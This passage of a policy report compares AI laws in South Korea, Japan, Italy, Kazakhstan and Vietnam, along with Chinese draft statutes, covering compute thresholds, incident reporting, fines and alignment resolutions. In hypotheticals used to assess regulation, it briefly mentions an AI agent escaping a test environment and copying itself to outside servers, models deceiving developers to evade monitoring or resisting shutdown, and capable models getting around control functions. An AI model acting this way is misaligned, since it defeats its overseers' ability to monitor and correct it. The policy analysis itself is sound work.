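Industry and civil society both dislike these rules, for opposite reasons. When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, companies warned that regulation would make them less competitive. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil-society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent". APC, an international network of campaign groups, published a Korean critique pointing out that the act bans no uses of AI. The critique's examples of unaddressed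 dangers included police cameras that track people and predict crime.

The critics are right that the act contains no bans. The EU forbids several AI practices outright, while the Korean act only attaches duties to the uses it covers. Lee illustrates what this means for victims with xAI's chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 let users turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. Under the Basic Act, xAI's violation would have been a missing label. A different South Korean law punishes people who make sexual deepfakes with up to five years in prison.

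Businesses complain about uncertainty. In a survey of 101 South Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, 98% said they weren't ready to comply. Lee adds that the decree leaves the ministry to decide which systems are high-impact based on how widely people use a system, how serious and frequent its risks are, and what kind of application it is. A small company can't easily predict the result. South Korea's human rights commission also worried that unclear wording would leave gaps and loopholes.

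The rules for high-impact AI do not cover a very capable model with no particular use. The ability to write dangerous computer code, for example, does not make a model high-impact AI if no one uses the model in a listed area. The relevant rule for such a model is Article 32.

### Article 32, step by step

When the act took effect, officials presented this article as a world first. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, wrote that South Korea was the first country with legal safety requirements for high-performance or "frontier" AI. This is true only because the EU, whose duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, is not a country.

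A company has to go through four steps:

1. It works out whether the article applies. The enforcement decree sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them. Its training must have used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must risk a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or basic rights.
2. It identifies, assesses and reduces the risks over the whole life cycle of the system, including development and training as well as use.
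3. It sets up a risk-management system to watch for safety incidents and respond to them.
4. It submits the results to the science minister. A foreign company's Korean representative does this on its behalf.

The developer doesn't need the minister's approval to release the model, and the act sets no level of risk at which the developer must withhold it. By comparison, a company that signs the EU's code of practice must set limits in advance and act when a model exceeds them.

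Article 32 refers only to training compute and leaves the figure to the government. Officials added the other two conditions. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* covers the September 2025 draft, in which the ministry combined the compute threshold with criteria that the minister would announce later. By January 2026 those criteria had become conditions in the decree. It thus made the duty narrower than the article alone would suggest, although basic laws are meant to leave such details to decrees.

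A ministerial notice is to give the details. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes an earlier draft, which already combined the compute test with risk-based criteria and set reporting deadlines. The ministry was consulting on the notice again in August 2026, seven months after Article 32 took effect. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sent the ministry a critique that sets out the notice's main terms.

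The draft would require a company to report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and fifteen to report the outcome. The last report would cover the cause, the extent of the damage, what the company had done about any remaining risk, and how it would prevent a recurrence.

The draft defines a risk as the possibility, and potential severity, of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights. An incident occurs when a malfunction or similar event causes such harm or seriously harms public safety. BSA argues that companies could not tell a reportable incident from a wrong answer, partly because the constitution's basic rights include privacy, property and the choice of a job. It proposes limiting reports to deaths, serious injuries and large losses.

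BSA's concern about vagueness is reasonable, but its proposal would make the article less useful against loss of control. Suppose an AI agent escapes a test environment and copies itself to an outside server, but the developer shuts it down before it hurts anyone. This might count as an incident under the ministry's draft but almost certainly would not under BSA's proposal. A regulator would want to know about such a near miss. California's frontier model law, which BSA quotes for comparison, covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Korean draft has no equivalent provision.

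### Which models cross the threshold

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

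A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

That is 20% over the Korean threshold and twelve times the EU's. The same model trained on 16 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the Korean threshold.

The formula needs care with models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large ones now do. If the trillion-parameter model activates 50 billion parameters at a time, the calculation uses 50 billion, and the total drops to 6 × 10^24. That is below even the European threshold. So a headline about a "trillion-parameter model" tells a reader very little about whether Article 32 applies. (Lee gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but that would measure the speed of a computer. The decree counts all the operations in a model's training.)

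No public document seems to name a model that met the conditions in January 2026 or meets them now. The compute condition was certainly within reach when the act took effect. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and several American companies already had clusters of that size or larger. At least one of the strongest models of late 2026 has very likely passed that mark. A model must also be "most advanced" and pose a broad and serious risk. These are matters of judgment, and the ministry hasn't publicly judged any named model on them.

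This uncertainty is a serious defect. If companies can argue that their models don't pose a broad and serious risk, those that looked least carefully for risks will find it easiest to do so. A better rule would presume that a model above the threshold is covered unless its developer shows otherwise, roughly as the EU does with its own threshold.

ITIF objects to any use of compute as a criterion, saying that the amount of compute does not reliably predict risk. It would delete the criterion from Article 32 and instead have the safety institute test systems in important sectors after their release, monitor failures and publish its findings, so that oversight would be based on how systems perform.

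ITIF is right that the threshold misses dangerous models trained with less compute. The two extra conditions don't fix this, because a model has to meet all three, so they can only reduce the number of models covered. But if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, ITIF's alternative of testing after release has a worse problem, because it comes too late for a model that someone has already used to design a pathogen or that has already escaped. The sensible course would be to use compute to decide which developers must report early, and test results to decide what happens next.

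BSA raises a problem with the draft notice, which counts fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) towards the total. A model with 1 trillion parameters might use 9.5 × 10^25 operations in its original training. If another company fine-tunes it on 1 trillion tokens, that adds 6 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If this is a "substantial modification", a term the draft doesn't define, the second company takes on every duty in Article 32, including those about the original training, which it had no part in and may know little about. The original developer has no duties, because its model was under the threshold.

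BSA would make the second company responsible only for the risks its own changes create. That seems fair to the company, but it would leave no one responsible for the rest of the model. Requiring the original developer to share its test results would address this problem better.

In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of academics, companies and civil-society organisations to review the act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable measure, and has asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the review is over. If the ministry agrees, Article 32 would remain in force during the review with no binding instructions on how to comply.

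### Fines and the grace period

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. Lee lists a fourth, leaks of sensitive information by members of the AI council, but these presumably come under the act's separate article on criminal penalties.

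The list does not include violations of Article 32. A company that ignores the article would first face an investigation and then an order to comply, and the ministry could fine it only if it disobeyed the order. The fine is trivial for the developers concerned. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 29-day training run described above would cost about $139 million, roughly 7,000 times the fine. Lee recommends higher penalties and contrasts the fine with the EU's maximum of €35 million.

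The ministry's power to give orders matters more than the fine. Its officials can inspect a company's premises and documents and order the company to stop a practice that breaks the act. A large company might ignore a $20,000 fine, but it probably would not want to openly defy the government of a country where it has millions of customers. The ministry has not yet tested this power against a major AI developer, and the power only helps if the ministry knows that something is wrong.

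For now, the Ministry of Science and ICT is barely using these powers. It announced with the draft decree that it would suspend fines for at least a year. Shin & Kim explain that the grace period also covers investigations, except in very unusual cases such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. A developer that has done nothing about Article 32 since January 2026 therefore faces little risk of an investigation or fine before January 2027 unless its system has already done serious harm, even though the article is meant to prevent such harm.

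The ministry argues that companies needed time, and its own delays partly support this. It had promised a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but published one on 8 September. The formal consultation ran from 12 November to 22 December, ending a month before the act took effect. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reports that the government then kept the decree largely unchanged and promised to apply it flexibly. The government also opened a help desk for businesses. One legislator had wanted to postpone the duties until January 2029, so the grace period was a compromise of sorts.

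Lee would rather phase in the duties at different dates, as the EU did, than extend the grace period again. This makes sense for Article 32 in particular. Thousands of small companies may need to find out whether their hiring tools are high-impact AI, but only a handful of developers in the world can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and most of them already publish safety policies of some kind. The ministry had little reason to give these developers the same extra year as a ten-person start-up.

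### Survival and control in the act and its first plan

The act is at level 3 on the scale of explicitness. It deals with harm to life, physical safety and basic rights, but does not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. The closest reference to these is the decree's condition of a "broad and serious" effect on human life, which an official could reasonably read as including a threat to everyone's life.

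Article 32 leaves the method of compliance to a ministerial notice, so the minister could require developers to test for loss of control without going back to parliament. The EU added its list of four risks similarly, through a code of practice under a generally worded statute. However, the ministry's draft of August 2026 covered only life, safety and rights.

The first basic plan under the act could also have included such wording. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which the council and the science ministry jointly issued in February 2026, covers 2026 to 2028. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, nearly all with a responsible ministry and a deadline. Its overall aim is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The opening pages describe AI as the means of restoring economic growth, and the plan's reference to a critical crossroads concerns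 national prosperity.

Its chapter on infrastructure and security contains the passages most relevant to existential risk. It warns that because AI agents make and carry out decisions on their own, errors or malicious manipulation could cause large-scale damage, and that robots and self-driving vehicles could physically endanger people. By the end of 2026, the science ministry and the privacy regulator must prepare measures against agents that malfunction, misuse their authority or get around their rules. The intelligence service is to work with other agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might create.

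This is more specific than anything in the act, and an agent that exceeds its authority is close to one that people can no longer control. But the drafters treat this risk mainly as a matter of office automation and data leaks, and the weapons threats as a matter of national security. The chapter mentions neither human extinction nor people losing control of AI, so it too belongs at level 3, although near the top. The intelligence service also has until mid-2027 to set up a permanent programme in which outside experts try to make public-sector AI systems fail, and this testing may prove more useful than stronger wording would have been.

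The next chapter includes a task to found a "national superintelligence research institute". The drafters argue that the United States is already building the foundations for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level ability across most fields, while South Korean researchers work in small, scattered groups. They want an independent institute with top researchers and long-term funding to work on technologies that could overturn the global balance of power in AI. The January 2026 amendment added an article on institutions for "securing AI technology", which presumably gives the project a legal basis.

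The entry for the institute covers staff, funding, independence and the necessary changes to the law. It doesn't assign the institute any work on keeping a superintelligent system under control, and it gives the AI Safety Institute no part in the project. The science ministry was supposed to open the new institute by the end of 2026, a few weeks before the ministry could impose its first fine under the Basic Act.

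## Japan's AI Promotion Act and its resolutions on alignment, 2025 to 2026

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an AI law with no penalties five months after South Korea's National Assembly passed its own AI law. A committee in each house attached a list of requests to the bill. In the first item on both lists, the committees asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which they described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The government has since adopted two national AI plans, and neither mentions alignment. It has done more about some of the other requests, and in November 2026 it outlined an amendment with safety duties and penalties for the companies behind the strongest AI systems.

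### Why the government wanted a law

Japan's Cabinet Office made its case for the bill on a single page, mostly with statistics, some of which showed that Japan had fallen behind in AI. Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, the twelfth highest in the world, compared with $3.8 billion in Britain, $7.8 billion in China and $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

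In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, about 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought they could use it safely under existing rules and laws. In China, 56% wanted regulation and 74% trusted the existing rules.

The theory behind the page seems to be that people avoid technology they distrust, so a law that reassured them would also raise use and investment. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. In Germany 65% wanted regulation, not far below Japan's 77%, yet Germans were almost four times as likely to use generative AI. The survey also doesn't show what kind of regulation the 77% had in mind, and probably few of them meant a law without penalties.

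People close to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had considered a stricter approach. In February 2024, four lawyers and a professor working with the party asked in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024) whether the most advanced "frontier" models needed legal regulation, noting that the EU, the United States and China were all moving toward it.

The government's study group then met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. In its interim report, *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ* (2025), the group favoured combining existing laws, guidelines, and government investigations followed by advice. It left any further rules on risk for later study. The bill followed this approach and left out the special duties for frontier models that five people had proposed. Three of them had another opportunity to raise the idea in 2026.

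### What the act contains

Japan's upper house passed the AI promotion bill on 28 May 2025. According to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025), both governing parties and three opposition parties voted for it. The law, Act No. 53 of 2025, is on promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. It has 28 articles and took full effect on 1 September 2025.

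The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to improve people's lives and develop the economy. Under the principles in Article 3, Japan should keep the ability to do its own AI research, make its AI industry more competitive, plan policy from basic research through to everyday use, and take a leading part in international cooperation. Only one principle is about harm. It requires preventive measures such as transparency, because AI used for wrongful purposes or in inappropriate ways could assist crime, leak personal information, infringe copyright or otherwise disturb people's lives and rights.

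The next articles require the national government to draw up and carry out AI policy. Citizens are to deepen their "understanding and interest" in AI and endeavour to cooperate with the government's measures. The wording is stronger for businesses, which "must cooperate" under Article 7. That article covers anyone who develops AI products or uses AI in business, so a bakery that uses a chatbot for invoices has the same duty as OpenAI. The act provides no sanction for either. *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) describes Article 7 as practically the only article addressed to companies.

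As is usual for a basic law, the act also sets up a headquarters to draft a basic plan for the Cabinet to approve. The prime minister leads this AI Strategic Headquarters, which is made up of every cabinet minister. It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask private companies for help when particularly necessary, but they can refuse.

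The act belongs at level 4 on the scale of explicitness, a step below South Korea's. It does not refer to extinction, catastrophe, loss of control or danger to life. The nearest phrase is "national security" in Article 3, which concerns the survival of the nation at most. The article mentions national security as a reason for Japan to have a strong AI industry, and the harms it lists are to privacy, property and public order, so the phrase does not move the act to level 3.

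### Guidance instead of penalties

The act gives the government two main ways to influence companies. One is to issue guidelines under Article 13, in line with international norms. In practice, these norms come mostly from the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 agreed in 2023, when Japan chaired the group.

Under Article 16, officials gather information on AI development and use, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. They can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The Japan News reported that the government may also publish the names of companies that misuse AI. No article of the Act mentions this, so the power presumably rests on the general wording of Article 16.

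Stronger action has to come under other laws. If someone uses AI to commit fraud, the police can act under criminal law, and a ministry that supervises an industry can act under that industry's statute. A review clause with no deadline requires the government to examine how the act is working as circumstances change, and to take further measures if it finds them necessary.

There is a reasonable case for this design. AI use in Japan was low, and vague duties backed by penalties could have discouraged companies that were only beginning to try it. Most of the leading models are American, and if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, only Japanese companies would bear the burden. Informal pressure has also had some success. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a policy paper from the party's digital committee, reports that requests from the government and the LDP led to some improvements after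 a foreign company's video generator produced many imitations of well-known Japanese works.

This approach works for copyright, where officials can learn from the first complaints, but it would not work for an irreversible accident. Article 16 provides for analysing infringements of people's rights that have already happened, and one member of a government working group later questioned whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Another member pointed out that industry laws apply close to the point of use, so no law covers the development and testing of models. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) takes both remarks from the minutes, which don't name the speakers.

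### What the two committees asked for

The lower house's Cabinet Committee adopted a supplementary resolution of 15 points, dated 24 April 2025. The upper house's Cabinet Committee followed on 27 May with 20 points, many in the same words. In the first point, which is identical in both resolutions, the committees state that AI research and use must not harm human dignity and ask the government to promote research and development from the standpoint of AI alignment.

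Alignment is a technical problem as well as an ethical one. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and the model may learn something different from what they intended. A chatbot may then flatter users or give false answers. A much more capable system with the wrong goals might deceive its developers or resist being switched off, so many researchers regard alignment as central to preventing loss of control.

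The committees didn't mention any of this or give a reason for wanting the research. They put it next to human dignity, which suggests they were thinking about ethics at least as much as control. The upper house's resolution reaches level 3 because other points in it call for safety measures and early detection of accidents. The research described in the sentence on alignment would help with a level 2 danger, but the sentence does not name that danger.

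A supplementary resolution has no legal force. Both resolutions list what the government "should" do when it applies the act, but nobody can sue if the government does nothing, and the alignment request has no deadline, budget or responsible ministry. A minister customarily replies that the government will respect the resolution. After that, its value is political, since members can quote it to ministers in later debates and officials who already want to carry it out can cite it when arguing with the finance ministry.

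The government's record suggests that this has some value. The table compares several of the committees' requests with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Request | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Promote research on AI alignment | No mention in either basic plan |
| Set up a panel of outside experts early | The headquarters created one on 12 September 2025 |
| Keep the act, the plan and the guidelines under constant review | Two plans in under seven months, then a review of the act |
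| Find effective measures against companies that ignore guidance | Outline of orders backed by penalties, November 2026 |
| Consider risk-based regulation if new risks appear that existing laws can't handle | The same outline, limited to high-performance AI |

The government may well have done most of these things without a resolution, since each suited a ministry's or minister's own plans. No ministry or minister seems to have had such plans for alignment research. Japan's environmental and biodiversity laws differed in a similar way, with a principle having most influence when officials had unfinished work for it to support.

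### The alignment request and the two basic plans

The headquarters adopted its guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025, and the Cabinet approved the first basic plan four days later. One Asia Lawyers Group treats these guidelines and a longer set for businesses, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026, as the practical code of conduct for companies in Japan. Both sets are voluntary, and they were unlikely to meet the alignment request because guidelines can advise developers to be careful but can't fund research.

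The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It lists wrong answers, bias, crime, excessive dependence on AI, privacy, disinformation and cyberattacks as risks. The plan belongs at level 3 because it treats cyberattacks as a risk to national security.

The first plan lists dozens of specific initiatives, nearly all assigned to a ministry, and none is for alignment research. The closest are projects to evaluate "trustworthy AI" that suits Japanese culture and customs, and support for technology that detects AI-generated content or controls what AI generates. The plan proposes the control technology as a remedy for disinformation. A ministry could still fund alignment work under a general heading such as basic research on AI, but the plan shows that the government had not made it a priority eight months after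 the first committee asked.

The first plan promised a revision every year, but the government started work on one sooner. On the day the headquarters adopted the guidelines, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to expand the plan by the following summer to include investment targets and institutional reforms. According to an April 2026 Cabinet Office discussion paper, working groups met on these subjects from February, including three sessions on the country's AI Safety Institute.

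A draft of the revised plan appeared in June. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) links the revision to the rise of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the growing danger of AI cyberattacks. The public had less than a week to comment on the draft. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, protested that a plan with such wide effects needed a comment period of about a month, and said it had made the same complaint about the guidelines.

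The Cabinet approved the revision on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office described AI agents that plan, act, check the results and correct themselves, and it called the risks "increasingly complex and serious". The more detailed Japanese text that went to the headquarters that month warns of a chain of malfunctions causing large-scale failures, and of agents that find unknown weaknesses in computer systems and attack them on their own. It also assigns the police and other agencies to counter terrorism that uses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

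The second plan gives a much more serious account of the dangers than the first, but it is still at level 3. It calls for developers to build "control functions" into the design of AI models and to test models against technical standards. This overlaps with alignment in purpose, but a control function restrains a model from outside, through filters or limits on what it may do, and a capable enough model can get around it. Like the first plan, the second doesn't mention alignment research, which tries to give the model itself the right goals.

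### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI models and helps write safety guidance, would be the obvious public body to take on alignment. Japan's AI act does not mention the institute, whereas South Korea's provides for one. A July 2025 government briefing from FPCJ (2025), a Tokyo press centre for foreign journalists, assigned AISI to study AI security and develop tools for it. It separately listed gathering information on the safety measures of large technology companies.

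In December 2025 the government decided to roughly double AISI's staff. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported the plan while it was still a draft. The first basic plan calls for this expansion "immediately" and takes as its benchmark Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about 200 staff and had an initial budget of about £100 million (20 billion yen). The Cabinet Office gave no equivalent figures for AISI, and the second plan contains none, so it is impossible to tell from the plans how close a doubled AISI would be to the British institute.

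The LDP's policy paper of May 2026 asked for more, including secure funding and salaries high enough to attract good engineers from Japan and abroad. The second plan adopts the general idea and gives AISI additional tasks: testing high-performance models for abilities that could threaten national security, collecting reports of weaknesses and accidents from other countries, and writing safety guidelines for AI agents. The government also wants a procedure for passing AISI's test results to the officials who write the rules, which would give the tests some practical effect.

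These jobs are useful, and testing may be the better use of a small staff. But a test can only show that a model is dangerous. Someone still has to know how to make it safe, and Japan is in effect leaving that to the foreign companies that build the models.

### From advice to orders

In its May 2026 paper, the governing LDP's committee argued that lawmakers could no longer wait for a serious accident before starting to write a law. It wanted the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for "malicious" companies that ignore requests under Article 16. One of its concerns was that in an emergency Japan would know less than other governments, which have wider powers to demand information.

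The same paper contains one of the most direct passages on extreme risk in any Japanese policy document of the period. It calls on the government to lead international discussions on when to audit especially powerful models that could threaten society and how to contain them if they do. This passage is level 2, although a party paper is not binding. The Cabinet's plan two months later kept the international discussions on powerful models but left out containment.

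A Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the act on 28 October 2026. The group's founding documents refer to fears that high-performance AI could put people's lives in serious danger through misuse or unexpected behaviour. Its seven members include Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, who had asked about frontier models in 2024.

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials sorted AI risks into four categories by whether the system was above or below some level of performance and whether the risk was one of a few specified kinds. They saw a strong need for binding law in only one category, specified risks from high-performance AI. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three.

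Nihon Jiji Shimbun also described the outline that the group produced a week later. It would add five things to the act:

1. a duty on providers of high-performance AI services to take safety measures;
2. a duty to report serious harm and to answer the government's requests for information;
3. a government power to recommend safety measures, and then to order them;
4. penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order;
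5. a larger role for AISI.

The group's best evidence for a change was that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. The outline doesn't name the companies or the investigations, so it is hard to judge how serious the refusals were. Still, they show the main weakness of a law that relies on goodwill, which is that the companies it most needs to reach are the most likely to ignore it.

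The working group kept as much of the old approach as it could. It rejected a general AI law and chose what it called "indirect" penalties. A company that neglected safety would be penalized only if the government asked it for a report or recommended a measure and it failed to comply. South Korea's duty on large models works in much the same way. The rules would cover foreign services once enough people in Japan used them. Most of the duties would probably not apply to a company that only builds someone else's model into its product.

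Six companies gave evidence at the second meeting, and those whose papers are public disagreed about how much to regulate. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts "insufficient" and supported binding duties for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release, and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, mainly wanted the rules to apply equally to foreign companies and to protect trade secrets.

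The outline is closer to Google's position on incident reports, which is a weakness. A company would have to report serious harm that had occurred, but apparently not a near miss, which the government could ask about only if it heard of it some other way. The duties also apply to providers of an AI service. A model still in the laboratory is presumably not yet a service, so Japan could end up with the same gap that some lawyers see in the EU's act. The group had planned to discuss which stages of research and development to regulate, and may still close this gap.

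Officials also had to decide which models count as high-performance. They showed the group the EU's threshold for training compute and California's higher one, but chose neither. One member wanted the law to rely on capability tests as well as compute. This seems right, and it would give AISI's evaluations a legal purpose.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that the government hoped to finish it soon and submit it to the Diet. Jiji emphasised the duty to prevent cyberattacks, while a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese site IT Home described the bill as a response to threats such as AI going out of control. The working group's phrase was "unexpected behaviour" that causes serious disruption to society. This is milder than loss of control, since a chatbot that gives a strange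 answer also behaves unexpectedly, but the reference to serious disruption brings it close enough for level 2. If the Diet keeps this wording, Japan's act would move from the bottom of the scale to a level above South Korea's.

Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports that disobeying an order would carry a fine of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and up to a year in prison for individuals. Companies with inadequate safety measures would also face inspections. The outline of 18 November contained no amounts, so these figures may change. The fine would be roughly thirty times South Korea's but small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and its managers in Tokyo might be more concerned about the prison term.

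## General AI laws in Italy, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, and China's drafts

Italy, Kazakhstan and Vietnam each passed a general AI law in the last months of 2025. Unlike Japan, which started with principles and spent late 2026 preparing to add duties and fines, all three combined principles and sanctions from the start. Their laws open much like a basic law, with aims, principles and tasks for the government, then set out crimes, bans or rules on who pays for damage. None mentions human extinction.

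China has far stronger AI companies than any of these countries but has no general AI law. Chinese scholars have drafted several, and the country's cyberspace regulator has published unusually direct warnings about AI escaping human control.

### Italy's law beneath the EU act

Italy's Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025 took effect on 10 October and made Italy the first EU member with a general AI law of its own. The EU AI Act already applied there directly, so parliament had little room to regulate AI developers. Under Article 3, the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the EU act.

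Much of what remained was standard for a basic law. Its stated aim is the correct, transparent and responsible use of AI, with people at the centre. Its principles include safety, transparency, respect for human autonomy, and human oversight and intervention. The government must update a national AI strategy at least every two years. Two existing agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity, supervise the field.

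The binding rules mostly concern particular professions. Judges must interpret the law and weigh the evidence themselves, doctors keep the final decision on treatment, and lawyers must tell clients which AI systems they use. Parliament also made it a crime to harm people by spreading AI-generated fakes of them without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison.

Italy's AI law differs most from the East Asian model in how it delegates power. Italy's constitution lets parliament authorise the government, within set limits, to write decrees that have the full force of a statute, unlike South Korea's enforcement decree. Article 24 of the AI law authorises the government to create a criminal offence of failing to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems, where the failure creates a concrete danger to life, public safety or the security of the state.

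That wording is level 3 on the explicitness scale. The offence requires only danger, so it could cover a near miss, which Japan's planned reporting duty apparently would not. However, the offence does not take effect until a decree defines it, and parliament gave the government twelve months to issue one.

### Kazakhstan's bans and risk classes

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's law on artificial intelligence on 17 November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its principles include fairness, transparency, accountability and the priority of human well-being. Much of the rest resembles the EU's AI law but is shorter. The law sorts AI systems into three risk classes, requires labels on AI-generated content, and prohibits uses such as subliminal manipulation and social scoring. The country's code of administrative offences sets the fines.

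The highest class covers systems whose failure or shutdown could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, security, the economy or people's lives, which puts the law at level 3. This definition suits software that runs a power grid, where the danger is that it stops working. Loss of control is almost the opposite problem, because the system keeps working and people can't stop it.

### Vietnam's ethics framework and liability rules

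Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It annulled a chapter on AI that the Assembly had put into a law on the digital technology industry earlier in 2025.

Providers sort their own systems into three tiers. High-risk systems, which could significantly harm life, health, people's rights or national security, face the strictest checks. The medium tier is mainly for systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI.

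Article 26 is the part most like a basic law. According to the English text in Viet Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*, the science minister must issue a national ethics framework based on four principles. The first is safety, including the prevention of harm to human life, health, dignity and "spiritual life". Another is the promotion of well-being, prosperity and sustainable development "for humanity, communities, and society". A minister could read that phrase as covering threats to human survival, but the drafters were thinking of making humanity better off, so the article stays at level 3.

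Vietnam's government only "encourages" companies to apply the framework, but the framework also guides the drafting of standards and of technical regulations, which officials can enforce. Vietnam's legislators therefore included a way to turn principles into enforceable rules in the article itself, whereas Japan's environmental law left that step to later political decisions.

The later articles are much firmer. During an inspection, companies must hand over technical files, logs, training data and any other information officials need to find the cause of an incident. Japanese officials, by contrast, have had to rely on requests, which some companies refused. Vietnamese agencies that use high-risk AI must publish an impact assessment, except for secrets and personal data. The assessment must show that people can supervise the system and intervene.

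Under Article 29, an organisation that deploys a high-risk system must pay compensation if the system harms someone, even if everyone used it correctly. A hospital would pay for a diagnostic program's mistake, and could recover the money from the developer only if they had agreed to this. This gives hospitals a reason to buy carefully and to bargain with developers. The rule is less useful against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one and the developer would be liable only indirectly. Article 29 also provides for administrative and criminal penalties, but leaves the details of the administrative ones to a government decree.

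The transitional rules contain the provision most relevant to extreme risk. Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authorities can demand that a provider suspend or shut down a system "likely to cause serious damage". This lets them act before any damage occurs, a power several richer countries still lack. However, the clause covers only these older systems, and a shutdown order achieves little once a system has copied itself elsewhere.

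### The Chinese scholars' drafts of 2024

In March 2024 seven Chinese experts, six law professors and an engineer from a research academy under the industry ministry, circulated a complete draft AI statute of 96 articles, which has no official status. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines a long chapter on promoting AI with detailed duties, which makes it closer to the EU act than to Japan's law.

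Article 9, titled "Principle of Human Intervention", only requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision and audits. Article 35 would let people reject an AI decision that significantly affects their rights and ask for a new one with human participation. Other provisions would allow government bodies, courts and doctors to use AI decisions only as a reference.

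These rules protect people from unfair decisions. Article 56 comes closest to addressing loss of control. Under it, the developer of a critical system "may" interrupt the system's operation in an emergency and must resume it promptly once the risk is gone. A drafter mainly worried about losing control would have required the interruption and been less concerned about the restart.

"Critical AI" is the draft's strictest general category. Article 50 includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". Zhang and colleagues gave no figures and didn't explain whether a model must reach all three levels. If it must, a very powerful model would not count as critical until many people were using it.

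Articles 51 to 57 would require the developer of a critical system to have a safety department, a named person in charge and an emergency plan, and to carry out a safety assessment at least once a year, with a report to the regulator. Under Article 62, officials would also carry out random inspections and tests, commission outside audits when necessary, and organise regular emergency drills. South Korea's law requires risk management from developers of the largest models but no comparable drills.

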